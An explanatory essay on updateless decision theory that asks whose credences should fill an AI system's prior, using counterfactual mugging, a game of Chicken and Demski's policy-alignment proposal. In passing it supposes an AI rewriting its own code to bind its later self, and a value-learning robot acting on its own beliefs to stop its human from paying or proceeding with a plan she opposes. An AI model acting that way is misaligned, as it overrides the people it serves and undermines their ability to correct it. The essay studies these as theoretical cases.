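# Whose beliefs should serve as an AI system's updateless prior

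## What is an updateless prior, and why does it matter whose beliefs fill it?

An updateless agent chooses a complete plan based on one fixed set of beliefs, called its prior, and follows that plan whatever it later learns. The idea took shape on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, where Wei Dai asked in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) what decision procedure an AI should run if it had access to its own source code. His answer became known as updateless decision theory (UDT).

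Anyone who builds an updateless AI system has to choose whose beliefs fill its prior. The designers could write in their own beliefs at the time, keep the beliefs that a language model shows after training on human writing, or wait until the system can reason about binding itself to future acts and use the beliefs it has then. An ordinary agent can correct a poor starting belief as evidence comes in, but an updateless agent keeps judging its plans by that belief, so a mistake in the prior can last as long as the agent does.

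### Credence, evidence and expected utility

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). Before the first draw from an urn, an observer who knows it holds five red balls and five white ones has a credence of 1/2 that the first ball will be red, and 5/10 × 4/9 = 2/9 that the first two will both be red. These starting credences are her prior.

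Suppose the first ball comes out red. The observer conditions on that evidence by dropping the possibilities it rules out and scaling up her credences in the rest until they again sum to 1. Her credence that the second ball is red becomes her prior credence that both balls are red divided by her prior credence that the first is red, which is 2/9 ÷ 1/2 = 4/9.

Credences guide choices through expected utility. Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the agent, and in the examples below one dollar counts as one unit. The expected utility of a choice is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the credence that it would follow. Suppose that after the first draw somebody offers the observer a bet that wins her $10 if the second ball is red and loses her $9 if it is white. If the first ball was red, the bet is worth 4/9 × $10 − 5/9 × $9, or about −$0.56,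 and she should decline. If the first ball was white, the bet is worth about $1.56, and she should accept. An agent that revises its credences on each observation and then picks the best act by the revised credences is called an updateful agent.

The same problem can also be solved without revising any beliefs. A policy is a rule that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. With two possible observations and two possible acts, the bettor has four policies, and she can rank them all before the first draw. Under the prior, betting only after a white ball is worth $0.78, betting always is worth $0.50, never betting is worth nothing, and betting only after a red ball loses $0.28. The best policy is to act exactly as the updateful agent does. Dai made this point using an urn with the same contents. His algorithm was scored on how accurately it predicted each draw, and the predictions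 that maximized its average score were the ones ordinary conditioning would have produced.

An updateless agent uses its observation to determine which line of its policy applies, but the observation never changes the credences by which the agent ranked the policies. For the urn, this makes no difference to what the agent does. Updateless and updating agents act differently when the payoff in one branch depends on what the agent would do in another. A branch is one of the ways things could have gone according to the prior, including those the agent now knows did not happen.

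### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov (2009) devised the standard example in *Counterfactual Mugging*, with stakes of $100 and $10,000. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) retells it with $10 and $100. Omega, a powerful and honest being that predicts the agent perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega predicts whether the agent would have paid on heads, and gives the agent $100 if so. The agent learns of the game only after the coin has landed heads.

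An updateful agent that sees heads lowers its credence in tails to 0. It then refuses to pay, because paying would lose it $10 and gain it nothing. Omega predicts this refusal, so the agent would have received nothing on tails either.

Before the toss, however, the policy of paying is worth 0.5 × (−$10) + 0.5 × $100 = $45, and the policy of refusing is worth $0. Somebody who heard about the game in advance would want to bind herself to pay. Nesov suggests a contract with a third party under which she forfeits $1,000 if she turns Omega down. Such a contract is a commitment, which binds the agent now to a later act that may look bad when the time comes. In Nesov's story there is no time to sign anything, so the agent's way of reasoning has to replace the contract. The updateless agent pays because paying is part of the policy that was best by its prior.

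The example is artificial, but its structure is common. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* gives the case of Alice, who threatens to beat up Bob if he steals from her. Once Bob has stolen, carrying out the threat only makes her worse off, so an updateful Alice does nothing. A Bob who can foresee this steals. If Bob rarely steals from people who follow through, Alice does better by being such a person, even though she will occasionally have to carry out the threat. The same page gives AI designers in particular a reason to care. A system that wants to bind its later self but cannot trust that self to comply has an incentive to rewrite its own code, which is risky.

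### Wei Dai's two rules

Written out, the updateful rule is as follows: on observing *o*, take the act *a* with the highest E(*u* | *a*, *o*), which is the expected utility given both the act and the observation. (This is the evidential form of the rule. Causal decision theorists replace "given the act" with "if the agent were to bring the act about", a difference that does not matter here.)

Under Dai's first rule, now called UDT 1.0, the agent does not condition on its observation. When it observes *o*, it takes the act *a* with the highest E(*u* | my policy prescribes *a* at *o*), computed from the prior. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that sees heads compares the expected value of paying on heads, $45, with that of refusing on heads, $0, and pays.

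UDT 1.0 chooses its response to each input separately, and Dai noticed in 2010 that such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. In LessWrong's example, an experimenter tosses a coin, shows it to the agent, and asks it to choose between $10 and $20. The experimenter also simulates what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two choices differ. The best policy is to choose $20 in both cases. But suppose the agent's prior assigns credence *r* to its choosing $20 on the other side of the coin, whatever it chooses on this one. Then choosing $20 has an expected value of 20*r* dollars, and choosing $10 has an expected value of 10(1 − *r*). If *r* is below 1/3, the agent chooses $10, so its low credence that it would choose $20 is self-fulfilling.

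Dai's repair, UDT 1.1, has the agent evaluate whole policies. The agent again uses the prior to compute E(*u* | my policy is π) for every policy π, picks the policy with the highest value, and does what that policy prescribes for its actual observation. In the coin case, it directly picks "$20 on both sides". McAllister's short formal restatement, *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, shows that the whole calculation uses no input, so an agent that remembers the result never has to compute an expected utility again.

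No practical system could follow UDT 1.1 exactly. Demski and colleagues point out that a powerful agent cannot choose its response to every possible situation in one enormous computation, and has to do some fresh thinking when a situation arises. They find UDT 1.0 more promising in this respect, though it needs extra assumptions to keep the agent out of traps like the one above. Each rule uses a single set of prior credences for every decision and never updates them on evidence.

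### How much rests on the prior

The $45 expected value of paying in counterfactual mugging comes from even odds. If *q* is the prior credence in the branch where Omega gives the reward, the expected value in dollars is 100*q* − 10(1 − *q*) = 110*q* − 10, which is positive whenever *q* is above 1/11. An updateless agent with a prior credence of 0.5 therefore pays, while one with a credence of 0.05 refuses because it expects to lose $4.50 by paying.

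Nothing the agent learns after the toss enters this formula. Even if it becomes as certain as anyone can be that the coin landed heads, its answer stays the same. In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Abram Demski extends the example, using Nesov's original stakes. Omega returns every week, forever, and asks for another $100 because of the same single toss. Had the coin landed the other way, Omega would have brought $10,000 every week to an agent that pays. Judged by the prior, each week's offer is as good as the first, so the updateless agent still pays in the hundredth week. Demski suspects that many people who would pay once will feel foolish by then, and he sees this as a reason for some compromise between updating and not updating.

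The agent's answer can also depend on beings it has not met. In a comment on Nesov's post, one reader proposed No-mega, which rewards exactly those people who would have refused Omega. Suppose No-mega gives $100, and the agent's prior credence is *r* that it will meet No-mega and 1 − *r* that it will meet Omega. Paying Omega is then worth 45(1 − *r*) and refusing is worth 100*r*. The agent should therefore be the kind that pays only if *r* is below 9/29, or about 0.31, as another reader worked out with stakes in the same proportion. An agent facing Omega knows it did not meet No-mega, but an updateless agent whose prior covers both still takes No-mega into account.

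A participant in the same discussion reasonably asked whether the agent's prior should cover both beings. If the agent reasons from before it knew which being it would face, No-mega counts. If it reasons from a point at which it knows that Omega has come and the coin has gone against it, paying only loses money. The usual calculation uses a point between these, where the agent knows the rules of the game but not how the coin landed. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, call the moment whose epistemic standpoint an agent adopts when it goes updateless "time 0". Choosing a different time 0 can change the agent's decision, just as changing a credence can.

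None of this causes trouble in the textbook problem, because the person who writes the problem also supplies the prior. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, a LessWrong post from July 2009, discusses where the two 0.5s come from, and the immediate answer is that Omega said the coin was fair. Demski observes that even this prior has to be constructed. The story describes a coin that has already landed, so whoever feeds the problem to UDT has to build a prior in which both results are still possible. Outside a textbook nobody supplies the odds, so an AI system that has to deal with strangers needs some other source for its initial credences about how they behave.

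### A game of Chicken

Macé and colleagues supply an example in which the source of the credences decides the outcome. Two drivers head straight at each other, and each can dare (keep going) or swerve. One of them, Alice, is the agent whose choice is in question. The other driver moves first, and Alice sees that move before she makes her own. Her payoffs are:

- 0 if she dares and the opponent swerves
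- −1 if she swerves and the opponent dares
- −10 if both dare and the cars collide

Alice does not know whether her opponent is normal or crazy, and *p* is her prior credence that he is crazy. A normal opponent foresees her policy perfectly and responds optimally, so he dares if she would give way and swerves if she would not. A crazy opponent dares whatever her policy is.

Macé and colleagues also call an opponent "crazy" if he dares by accident or because he has wrongly predicted that Alice will swerve. They concede that crazy opponents may be quite unlikely in a literal game of Chicken. They think more plausible counterparts appear in bargaining, where the other side may already have committed to a view of fairness that Alice has never considered.

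Alice has four policies, since she has two possible observations and two acts. Always swerving earns the same as swerving only when the opponent dares, because every opponent dares against either policy. Daring only when the opponent dares is worse than always daring, because it leads to the same collision with a crazy opponent and gives up the advantage when a normal one swerves. That leaves always daring and swerving only when the opponent dares.

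If Alice always dares, a normal opponent foresees it and swerves, which gives her 0. A crazy opponent dares, and she gets −10. The policy is therefore worth −10*p*.

If Alice swerves when dared, a normal opponent foresees this and dares, and a crazy one dares too. She gets −1 either way, so the policy is worth −1 whatever *p* is.

Always daring is the better policy when −10*p* is greater than −1, that is, when *p* is below 1/10. When *p* is above 1/10, swerving when dared is better.

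An updateful Alice never uses the threshold. She sees the other car coming and conditions on the fact that her opponent has dared. She then gets −1 if she swerves and −10 if she doesn't, whichever type of opponent she faces, so she swerves regardless of her credence that he is crazy. A normal opponent who can foresee this has nothing to fear from daring, so he dares. The updateful Alice therefore gets −1 against every opponent, including those who would have swerved if they had expected her not to.

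An updateless Alice with a prior credence of 0.02 that her opponent is crazy adopts the policy of always daring, which has an expected value of −0.2 by her prior. Nearly all her opponents swerve. Occasionally one dares, which is conclusive evidence that he is crazy, since crazy opponents always dare and normal ones foresee her policy and always swerve. Conditioning on his dare would raise her credence that he is crazy from 0.02 to 1. She knows this, but she still drives on and crashes, because her policy was chosen using the 0.02. It is hard to see how she could have the benefit of the policy without these crashes. If she swerved whenever the evidence became strong enough, normal opponents would foresee that too and dare.

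The calculation assumes that Alice's prior includes the crazy opponent and that 0.02 is a sensible credence. An agent that had never thought of him would face a further difficulty, and a credence that is too low or too high also causes problems.

### Three candidates for the prior

Suppose an AI system is in Alice's position, and let *p* be the credence in its prior that an opponent is crazy. The three sources could easily yield different values of *p*. The designers may have dealt mostly with sober negotiators. Feuds and reckless drivers may be more common in human writing than in daily life. The system may arrive at its own number once it understands what commitments are and why other agents make them. The credences in the table are invented for illustration.

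| Whose credence fills the prior | Invented value of *p* | Worth of always daring | Worth of swerving when dared | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The designers, at build time | 0.02 | −0.2 | −1 | Always dare |
| Text-derived beliefs | 0.20 | −2.0 | −1 | Swerve when dared |
| The system's own, once it can reason about commitment | 0.12 | −1.2 | −1 | Swerve when dared |

The utilities and the decision rule are the same in every row. The two systems will still behave differently when the other car keeps coming, because one has its designers' credence in its prior and the other has a credence left over from its training text. Experience won't remove this difference. Two updateful agents that met a run of crazy opponents would both come to expect more of them, and after enough encounters their different starting points would hardly matter. The updateless system with the designers' credence of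 0.02 would keep daring after the same run.

The disagreement also doesn't arise simply because one party is more careful than another. The designers' credence and the system's own are both honest estimates of how strangers behave, and they differ by only 0.10, but they fall on opposite sides of 1/10 and so prescribe different policies. The text-derived credence and the system's own differ by almost as much (0.20 against 0.12), yet they prescribe the same policy, and would even if the text-derived figure were 0.90. The payoffs determine whether the choice between two sets of beliefs matters, and the size of the gap between them is a poor guide. Whoever fixes the prior may not know in advance which payoffs the system will face.

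The three candidates are the designers' credences at build time, the beliefs derived from text, and the system's own credences once it can reason about commitment. The first question is whether any prior is correct or each only reflects someone's beliefs. Each candidate then needs its own case for and against. Other questions are how a mistake in the prior spreads through the system's behavior, and what happens when systems whose developers chose different priors interact. Some writers hope to make the choice matter less, either by letting the system revise its prior when it thinks of something its designers missed, or by leaving open which beliefs are right so that later reflection can settle it. If an error is locked in anyway, someone has to be held responsible for it.

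## Is there a right prior, or only somebody's prior?

In the game of Chicken, the three candidates put the chance that an opponent is crazy at 0.02, 0.20 and 0.12. Choosing one of these figures for the system's prior requires a standard for ranking them. Consistency is too weak a standard, because each figure lies between 0 and 1 and leaves the remaining probability to normal opponents. In *Rationality of Belief*, the economists Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler observe that economic theorists have required little more of beliefs than consistency, treating them like tastes, which may be strange as long as they fit together. Yet Morris (1995) noted that the great majority of economic models of agents with different information give every agent the same prior, and he asked why economists let utilities differ from person to person but not probabilities.

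### Why an agent rates its own credences highest

In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Demski argues with an imaginary critic who holds that the prior is subjective and that an agent "has no choice but to trust its own prior". The critic relies on Ben Levinstein's *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*. Suppose an agent uses its present credences to estimate how well it would do if it acted on various possible credences, and grades them accordingly. Its grades then tend to form a proper scoring rule, under which an agent expects the best grade for the credence it already has.

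Suppose somebody offers the agent a ticket that pays $1 if the next opponent is crazy, at a price drawn uniformly at random between $0 and $1. An agent acting on a credence *c* buys whenever the price is below *c*. If its real credence is *p*, it expects to make *pc* − *c*²/2 dollars, which is largest when *c* equals *p*. Designers whose credence is 0.02 expect a tiny gain from acting on 0.02 and a loss of 1.6 cents from acting on 0.20. A system whose credence is 0.20 expects to gain 2 cents by acting on its own figure and less than half a cent by acting on the designers'. Each side calculates that its own credence is the better one, so the calculation cannot settle a dispute between them.

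Demski replies that the argument works only against alternatives that the agent can write out in full. Alice can believe that Bob's credences are more accurate than hers because he has more of the relevant information, provided she does not know what they are. She can think the same of the credences she will have next year. Designers choosing a prior cannot write down what the system will believe after years of dealing with strangers, so Levinstein's argument gives them no reason to rate their own credences above the system's later ones.

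The critic accepts the point but denies that it requires a special procedure for replacing priors. An agent that trusts a source *Q* satisfies the reflection principle, *P*(*E* | *Q*(*E*) = *x*) = *x*. When it learns that the source's credence in *E* is *x*, it adopts *x* by ordinary conditioning. Demski answers that the agent would have to represent every way *Q* might turn out. If *Q* is at least as large and detailed as the agent's own beliefs, the agent may be unable to represent it within them.

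### The prior as a measure of caring

Wei Dai leans toward the view that all possible worlds are real and that probabilities express how much an agent cares about each, which makes the prior partly a statement of values. *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* also considers three other readings. The usual one is that only one possible world is real and probabilities express beliefs about which one it is. Another is that all possible worlds are real and probabilities express beliefs about which one the agent inhabits. The third is that some worlds are more real than others and probabilities measure how real each is.

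Dai's main reason is that the choice of a prior looks arbitrary. A prior that represents beliefs before any observation should express total ignorance, but every assignment of weights contains some information. For example, one well-known prior treats the history of the world as the output of a universal Turing machine (an idealized general-purpose computer) running on random input. There are many such machines, and anyone who inspected the prior could work out which one its author had picked, although no observation supported that choice. Appealing to evolution doesn't solve the problem, since evolution would need a starting prior of its own. The arbitrariness is less of a problem if the weights are values, because people are "allowed" to have arbitrary values, as Dai puts it. He admits that this may just add another hard problem to the existing ones about values.

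Dai (2001) illustrates the difference with a bet in the mailing-list post *relevance of the real measure*. Universes A and B have weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and they have the same history until an experiment comes out "a" in A and "b" in B. Before the experiment, somebody offers a $10 bet on "a" at even odds. The standard answer is to accept, because the bet is worth 0.9 × $10 − 0.1 × $10 = $8. If both universes exist and the weights measure concern, the answer depends on how much the bettor cares about each one. Someone who cares equally about what happens in A and B has no reason to bet either way, and someone who cares more about B should refuse, but neither has made a factual error.

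This reading suits updateless agents. After the coin has landed heads in counterfactual mugging, keeping a credence of 0.5 in tails seems odd, but continuing to care about what happens in that branch is less odd. The reading also blurs the line between asking whose beliefs should fill the prior and asking whose values should, because a change in probability can cancel a change in utility when calculating expected utility. For example, one Alice might have a credence of 0.20 that her opponent is crazy. A second Alice, with a credence of 0.02, would always make the same choices if she gave every outcome in the crazy branch ten times as much weight as the first Alice does, and outcomes in the normal branch slightly less. The possibility of a collision contributes 0.20 × (−10) = −2 to the value of daring for the first Alice, and 0.02 × (−100) = −2 for the second.

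Dai raises a similar puzzle in *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, and credits Vladimir Nesov with showing that the same preferences can be represented in several ways, some of which don't clearly separate beliefs from values. He thinks the puzzle matters for AI because people think beliefs can be corrected but values should be respected. His example is Coherent Extrapolated Volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI that works out what an ideal humanity would want, partly by replacing people's wrong beliefs with right ones. If the boundary between beliefs and values depends on how preferences are represented, the AI could override someone's values while claiming only to correct a mistake.

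A commenter on Dai's first post objected that if people can choose which worlds to care about, they might as well care only about worlds where everything goes their way. Dai answered that nobody actually cares that way, and that choosing to would be as pointless as changing one's utility function to make every outcome infinitely good. He asked whether the commenter, if convinced that all possible worlds are real, would put all his money into lottery tickets. If not, Dai argued, he already cares more about simple, orderly worlds. The commenter agreed this was a good point, but still suspected that his memories of failed wishes were evidence that only one simple world is real.

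The caring reading is most convincing for weights on whole universes, where no observation could favor one assignment over another. It is less convincing for Alice's credence about other drivers. Designers who choose 0.02 because nearly everyone they have negotiated with was sober can be wrong about how many strangers are reckless. If they saw better figures, they would think they had learned something about strangers, and their values would not change.

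### A correct prior that is not the most accurate one

Demski thinks a prior can be correct without being as accurate as possible. If a coin has landed heads, the most accurate credence in heads is 1. With that prior, even an updateless agent would refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, so the usual verdict that it should pay depends on 0.5 being the right credence to reason from. A strict subjectivist cannot call 0.5 the right credence, because on that view no coin is really fair and the odds describe only somebody's uncertainty. Demski concludes that choosing a prior for an updateless agent requires a normative standard "beyond mere accuracy".

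Demski thinks people can be mistaken about which prior they should use, even though the standard for getting it right is their own. He calls this view "subjectively objective" and compares it to Yudkowsky's account of morality. He reaches it by imagining builders who know the correct human utility function, have a working updateless agent, and need only supply a prior. His critic tells them to use humanity's own. But people do not know exactly what their prior is, and Demski thinks their uncertainty is really about which beliefs they endorse.

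In a footnote, Demski suggests what the standard might look like. He regards a coin toss as fair if he can naturally see it as part of a sequence in which the frequency of heads settles near one half and he can find no other pattern to exploit with his limited intelligence. For Alice, the correct credence would then be roughly the long-run share of crazy drivers among the opponents she cannot tell apart. This would give designers something to investigate, but it would not give everyone the same answer, because a more capable system may find patterns its designers missed, and people can disagree about which sequence a new opponent naturally belongs to.

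In a comment on the essay, Dai said he was not sure the prior is subjective. He considers it part of philosophy's overall project to find out what priors are and what, if anything, they should contain. Demski had framed the problem as one of learning, but Dai doubted that learning has much to do with it. Another commenter, who had helped formulate open-minded updatelessness, said the original proposal allowed for revising a prior through this kind of philosophical reflection, which could produce an objective prior if such a thing exists. If they are right, a developer who fixes a system's prior today is relying on unfinished philosophy, whichever of the three candidates it picks.

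### Beliefs as a design choice

The computer scientist Conitzer (2019) argues in *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence* that people who build AI systems have to decide where one agent ends and the next begins, what each agent aims for and, to some extent, how it forms beliefs. He considers the objection that designers should just aim for beliefs that reflect reality as well as possible, and answers that this instruction can be incomplete even when they know all the relevant odds.

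His main example is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty is put to sleep on Sunday while an experimenter tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she is woken once, on Monday. If it lands tails, she is woken on Monday and again on Tuesday, and in between a drug erases her memory of the first waking. Philosophers disagree about what her credence in heads should be when she wakes. Some say 1/2, because she always knew she would wake at least once and so has learned nothing new. Others say 1/3, because if the experiment were repeated many times, about a third of her awakenings would follow heads.

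Conitzer restates the problem for a car whose AI takes over only in dangerous situations and keeps no record of them. Half the cars have careful drivers, who get into one such situation, and half have careless drivers, who get into two. When the AI takes over, it has to judge the probability that its driver is careful. Among 100 careful and 100 careless drivers, half the drivers are careful, but 100 of the 300 dangerous situations involve a careful driver.

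A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent would accept one by one but that together guarantee a loss. Rachael Briggs showed that, in a certain class of cases, agents who answer 1/3 are safe from Dutch books if they follow causal decision theory, which judges acts by their effects, and agents who answer 1/2 are safe if they follow evidential decision theory, which judges acts by what they indicate. Conitzer had shown that, in a slightly wider class of cases, anyone who acts as evidential decision theory seems to recommend is vulnerable. Even so, he takes Briggs's result to suggest that for practical purposes it may not matter which credence designers choose, as long as they combine it with the right decision theory.

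He also considers dropping credences and comparing policies directly, but he is reluctant to. In complicated environments it helps enormously to separate forming beliefs from acting on them, and researchers already have many tools for each.

In Conitzer's example, the numbers of careful and careless drivers are fixed, and the only open question is how an agent without memory should count its own situations. His argument therefore doesn't let designers replace 0.20 with 0.02 just because they prefer the resulting policy. It does suggest that they should judge a prior together with the decision rule that will use it, because a credence that serves an updateful agent well may be a bad choice for an updateless one.

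### Hanson's condition on where a prior comes from

In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, the economist Hanson (2006) proposes judging a prior by its owner's beliefs about where it came from. If somebody learned that her strong belief that fleas can sing came from an experimenter adjusting her brain, keeping it would seem irrational. The standard models of rational agents can't represent this reasoning, because every agent in them always knows everyone's prior.

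Hanson therefore imagines that each agent had an earlier standpoint, before it knew which prior it would get. Its credences at that point, which he calls its pre-prior, cover both how the world is and which agents receive which priors. Write *R*ᵢ for the pre-prior of agent *i*, *p*₁ to *p*ₙ for the priors that the *n* agents receive, and *E* for any event in the world. Agent *i* is pre-rational if

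*R*ᵢ(*E* | *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ) = *p*ᵢ(*E*).

If the agent started from its pre-prior and then learned which priors everybody had received, it would arrive at the prior it has. The agent must therefore regard its own prior as evidence about the world. It must also believe that, once it knows its own prior, it can learn nothing more from other agents' priors.

Hanson imagines two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. If both are pre-rational, each must think that his own prior would have favored a finite universe only in situations where a finite universe was more likely, and that the other's prior does not track the truth in this way. Ordinary genetic chance applies equally to both, so they cannot both use it to explain their disagreement. Hanson concludes that agents who agree enough about where their priors came from must have the same prior. In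 *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, a blog post from twelve years later, he describes the alternative as believing that "my prior had special origins".

Dai applied the condition to an AI in *Reunderstanding Robin Hanson's Prerationality*. A programmer tosses a coin to decide whether the AI will have a credence of 0.6 or 0.4 that a second coin will land heads. To be pre-rational, the AI would need a pre-prior on which heads has probability 0.6 if the programmer installs the 0.6 credence and 0.4 if the programmer installs the 0.4 credence. But the AI knows that the two tosses are independent, so the probability of heads has to be the same in both cases, and no pre-prior satisfies the condition.

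The same check applies to Alice. Suppose her makers installed 0.02 but might have installed 0.20. To be pre-rational, she must believe that crazy opponents would have been ten times as likely in the situations where her makers chose the higher figure. That is plausible if they took the figure from a careful survey of drivers, since more crazy drivers would have raised the survey's result, but not if the figure depended on which engineer finished a draft first. The check also applies to beliefs absorbed from text, which pass only to the extent that the text would have been different if strangers had behaved differently.

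### Replies to Hanson

Hanson's pre-rationality condition is too strict a test for machines. In a comment on Dai's post, one reader imagined a lottery whose prize was an AI construction kit. Riana wins and builds an AI that gives any ticket a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning. Had the superstitious Sally won, her AI would have given Sally's next ticket a 1 in 10 chance. Riana's AI knows this and can reasonably conclude that Sally's AI would have been irrational. Hanson agreed that someone who believes "if a crazy person had programmed me, I'd have crazy beliefs" is not pre-rational as he defined it. He said he wanted to show that sane people who know each other to be sane cannot agree to disagree. Riana's AI fails the test only because somebody else might have built it badly, which is a poor reason to change its prior.

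Dai also asked how an agent that fails the test could change so that it passes. Hanson suggested that it keep its pre-prior and change its prior to whatever the condition requires. In Dai's example this changes nothing, because the AI with a credence of 0.6 finds that its prior agrees with its pre-prior. The mismatch arises only in the case where the programmer's coin landed the other way.

In *Reflections on Prerationality*, Dai tried an updateless solution. The two possible AIs are mirror images, so each can infer that if it moved to 0.5 the other would too, and 0.5 is the only figure the symmetry picks out. Dai was unsure whether agents need to change their beliefs this way at all, since an updateless agent already takes other possible versions of itself into account when choosing a policy. The solution also depends heavily on the symmetry. If one version of Alice has 0.02 and another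 has 0.20, there is no obvious probability for them to agree on. The ordinary average is 0.11, at which she should swerve when dared. Averaging the log-odds, the scale on which evidence adds up, gives about 0.07, at which she should always dare.

Another objection in the same post is that Hanson's reasoning seems to apply to values as well. Genes influence what people want as well as what they expect. If agents should reason as though they had learned their priors as information, perhaps they should treat their utility functions the same way and end up with similar values, which Dai thought absurd. Hanson replied that beliefs are about the world and values are about the agent, so it is reasonable for values to differ when only the agents differ. Anyone who accepts Dai's caring reading, on which the prior itself expresses values, cannot use this reply.

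Demski shares Hanson's intuition but does not know how to make it work. In *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, he points out that no actual agent has a pre-prior, so it is unclear why a rule stated in terms of pre-priors should persuade a real agent. Hanson allows an agent to use what it has learned during its life about how priors arise, and Demski gives an example in which this seems clearly right. Cosmic rays occasionally alter a robot's stored credences, and its designers have built it to repair them when it finds evidence of a hit. Hanson replied in the comments that he was offering one constraint on rationality, and that it was too much to expect a complete method for becoming rational from any starting point.

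An updateless system can use a discovery about where its prior came from only if its designers prepared for it. Suppose Alice learns that an engineer typed in her prior of 0.02 at random. She treats this as one more observation, and she would act differently only if her prior already included careless engineers and gave crazy opponents a different probability in the branches where such an engineer had chosen her number. Otherwise she keeps daring, so designers should ask where the number came from before they install it.

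## Should it be what the designers believe when they build the system?

Designers who have checked where their credences came from still need a reason to give the system those credences and not somebody else's. An imaginary critic in Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* tells builders to use "exactly our own prior". The critic's reason is that an agent with a broader prior would give up utility to benefit worlds its builders do not believe in, and one with a better-informed prior would refuse trades between branches that its builders would want it to make.

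A very broad prior, such as the Solomonoff prior, weights computer programs by the length of their descriptions. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* explains how it is built on a universal Turing machine. Nothing in it refers to Earth or to what its users think likely. Such a prior could lose the designers money if it gives too much weight to No-mega, a being that rewards only those who would refuse to pay Omega. If the designers assign a probability of 0.01 to the system meeting No-mega and 0.99 to it meeting Omega, they value paying Omega at 45 × 0.99 = $44.55 and refusing at 100 × 0.01 = $1. A system whose broad prior puts No-mega at 0.40 and Omega at 0.60 values paying at $27 and refusing at $40. It therefore refuses, for an expected loss of $43.55 by the designers' figures.

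The designers' policy wastes $13 according to the broad prior, so the comparison doesn't show whose credences deserve trust. If designers would change their estimate after talking to a better-informed colleague, they should talk to her before they build the system.

A prior that copies the designers' beliefs exactly also copies the gaps in them. An updateless agent has no reason to prepare for a possibility with a credence of 0, because that possibility adds nothing to the value of any policy. Demski points out that an agent needs a broad prior to learn what kind of world it is in, even though breadth lets strange worlds influence what it does on Earth.

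### Judging a machine's policy by human beliefs

Demski had already explored a similar idea in an earlier post, *Policy Alignment*, which he first called "Policy Approval" and renamed at Wei Dai's suggestion. He imagines a robot that helps a perfectly rational human. Write *P*ʜ and *U*ʜ for the human's credences and utilities. When the robot observes *e*, policy alignment requires the act *a* with the highest value of

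Σₛ *P*ʜ(*s* | the robot does *a* on observing *e*) × *U*ʜ(*s*),

where the sum runs over every way *s* the world could be. This is Dai's first rule with the human's prior in place of the robot's. Under the more familiar proposal, value learning, the robot learns the human's utilities and combines them with its own credences, *P*ʀ.

The two robots behave differently when the value learner's prior includes facts the human doesn't know. Suppose it contains the first million digits of pi, while the human knows no more than a hundred. Omega plays counterfactual mugging using a digit that only the robot knows instead of a coin, and asks for $10 because the digit is odd. The policy of paying has an expected value of $45 under the human's credence of 0.5, but it is a certain loss of $10 under the value learner's prior. The value learner refuses, and if Omega approaches the human, it may even try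 to stop her from paying. The policy-aligned robot pays. Demski concedes that this won't persuade anyone who thinks people should refuse in the original problem.

A commenter defended the refusal by comparing it to a lottery: an AI that knows the winning numbers should buy the ticket, even if its owner would object because she doesn't know what it knows. Demski answered that the owner's credences can already favor buying. The policy she evaluates can depend on what the AI finds out, so she only has to think that its beliefs about lotteries are reliable enough. If a $1 ticket pays $1 million and she gives the AI a one in a thousand chance of being right when it claims to know the numbers, buying has an expected value of $999 to her. The system therefore loses little here by treating its extra knowledge as an observation instead of including it in its prior. The pi case is different because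 the payment in one branch depends on the answer in the other.

In another of Demski's cases, the robot and the human disagree about a plan, with no trade between branches and no time to test who is right. Suppose the plan is worth 100 if it works and −100 if it fails. A robot with a credence of 0.9 in success values it at 80, and a human with a credence of 0.2 values it at −60. The value learner goes ahead, while the policy-aligned robot does not. Demski admits that the value learner might not actually go ahead, since it should know that people want a say in big decisions.

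Policy alignment also removes the need to separate beliefs from values. The two Alices always make the same choices, although one has a credence of 0.20 that her opponent is crazy and the other has a credence of 0.02 but cares ten times as much about what happens in the crazy branch. A value learner with its own credence of 0.05 would always dare for the first Alice, because that is worth −0.5 and swerving when dared is worth −1. It would swerve when dared for the second, for whom daring is worth −5 and swerving about −1.3. It would therefore need to know which Alice it was serving, and it could not learn this from her choices. A policy-aligned robot would not need to know, because it would act the same way for both.

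### How thin should the prior be?

Demski illustrates the danger of too much knowledge with another game. Omega puts $1,000 in a box if it predicts that the robot will take half the money, and $10 if it predicts that the robot will take all of it. Omega's algorithm is simple, and the robot's prior includes a short proof of what Omega does. The robot therefore treats the contents as settled, takes everything and gets $10. A robot that takes half could get $500.

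The commenter objected that such a proof would also settle what the robot does, leaving it nothing to decide. Demski replied that the robot might not recognize this, especially if Omega reasons from different axioms. It could know Omega's prediction and still be unsure of its own act, and its credences would no longer connect the two. The commenter said that in that case designers should leave the proof out, and a value learner with a good decision theory would get the $500.

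That works only if designers can remove this one proof and still leave the robot enough knowledge to understand the game. Demski calls this the problem of constructing a "thin prior". Removing more knowledge from the prior solves more decision problems, but eventually the agent knows too little to predict the results of its policies. His intuition is that the human prior is the right one to use.

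A human prior has one advantage over a prior that engineers make by deleting facts, because people already use it to foresee the consequences of what they do. But it would be a coincidence if people knew nothing that would make them refuse a trade worth making. Someone who knows a hundred digits of pi would refuse Omega's bargain if it depended on the fiftieth digit. Designers who know a good deal about the strangers their system will meet may likewise have ruled out some bargains before they build anything.

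### Objections to human beliefs

One objection to using the designers' beliefs is that human beliefs are often poor, and Demski's answer is only partly convincing. He says that a policy chosen using human credences will usually respond to evidence just as an updating agent would. If the human trusts some learning algorithm more than herself, her credences will also favor using its output. One commenter complained that the point of a smarter helper is to do things its owner couldn't have thought of, and Demski replied that the helper can still search through far more plans than its owner could. These replies don't help if the human distrusts an algorithm that deserves her trust.

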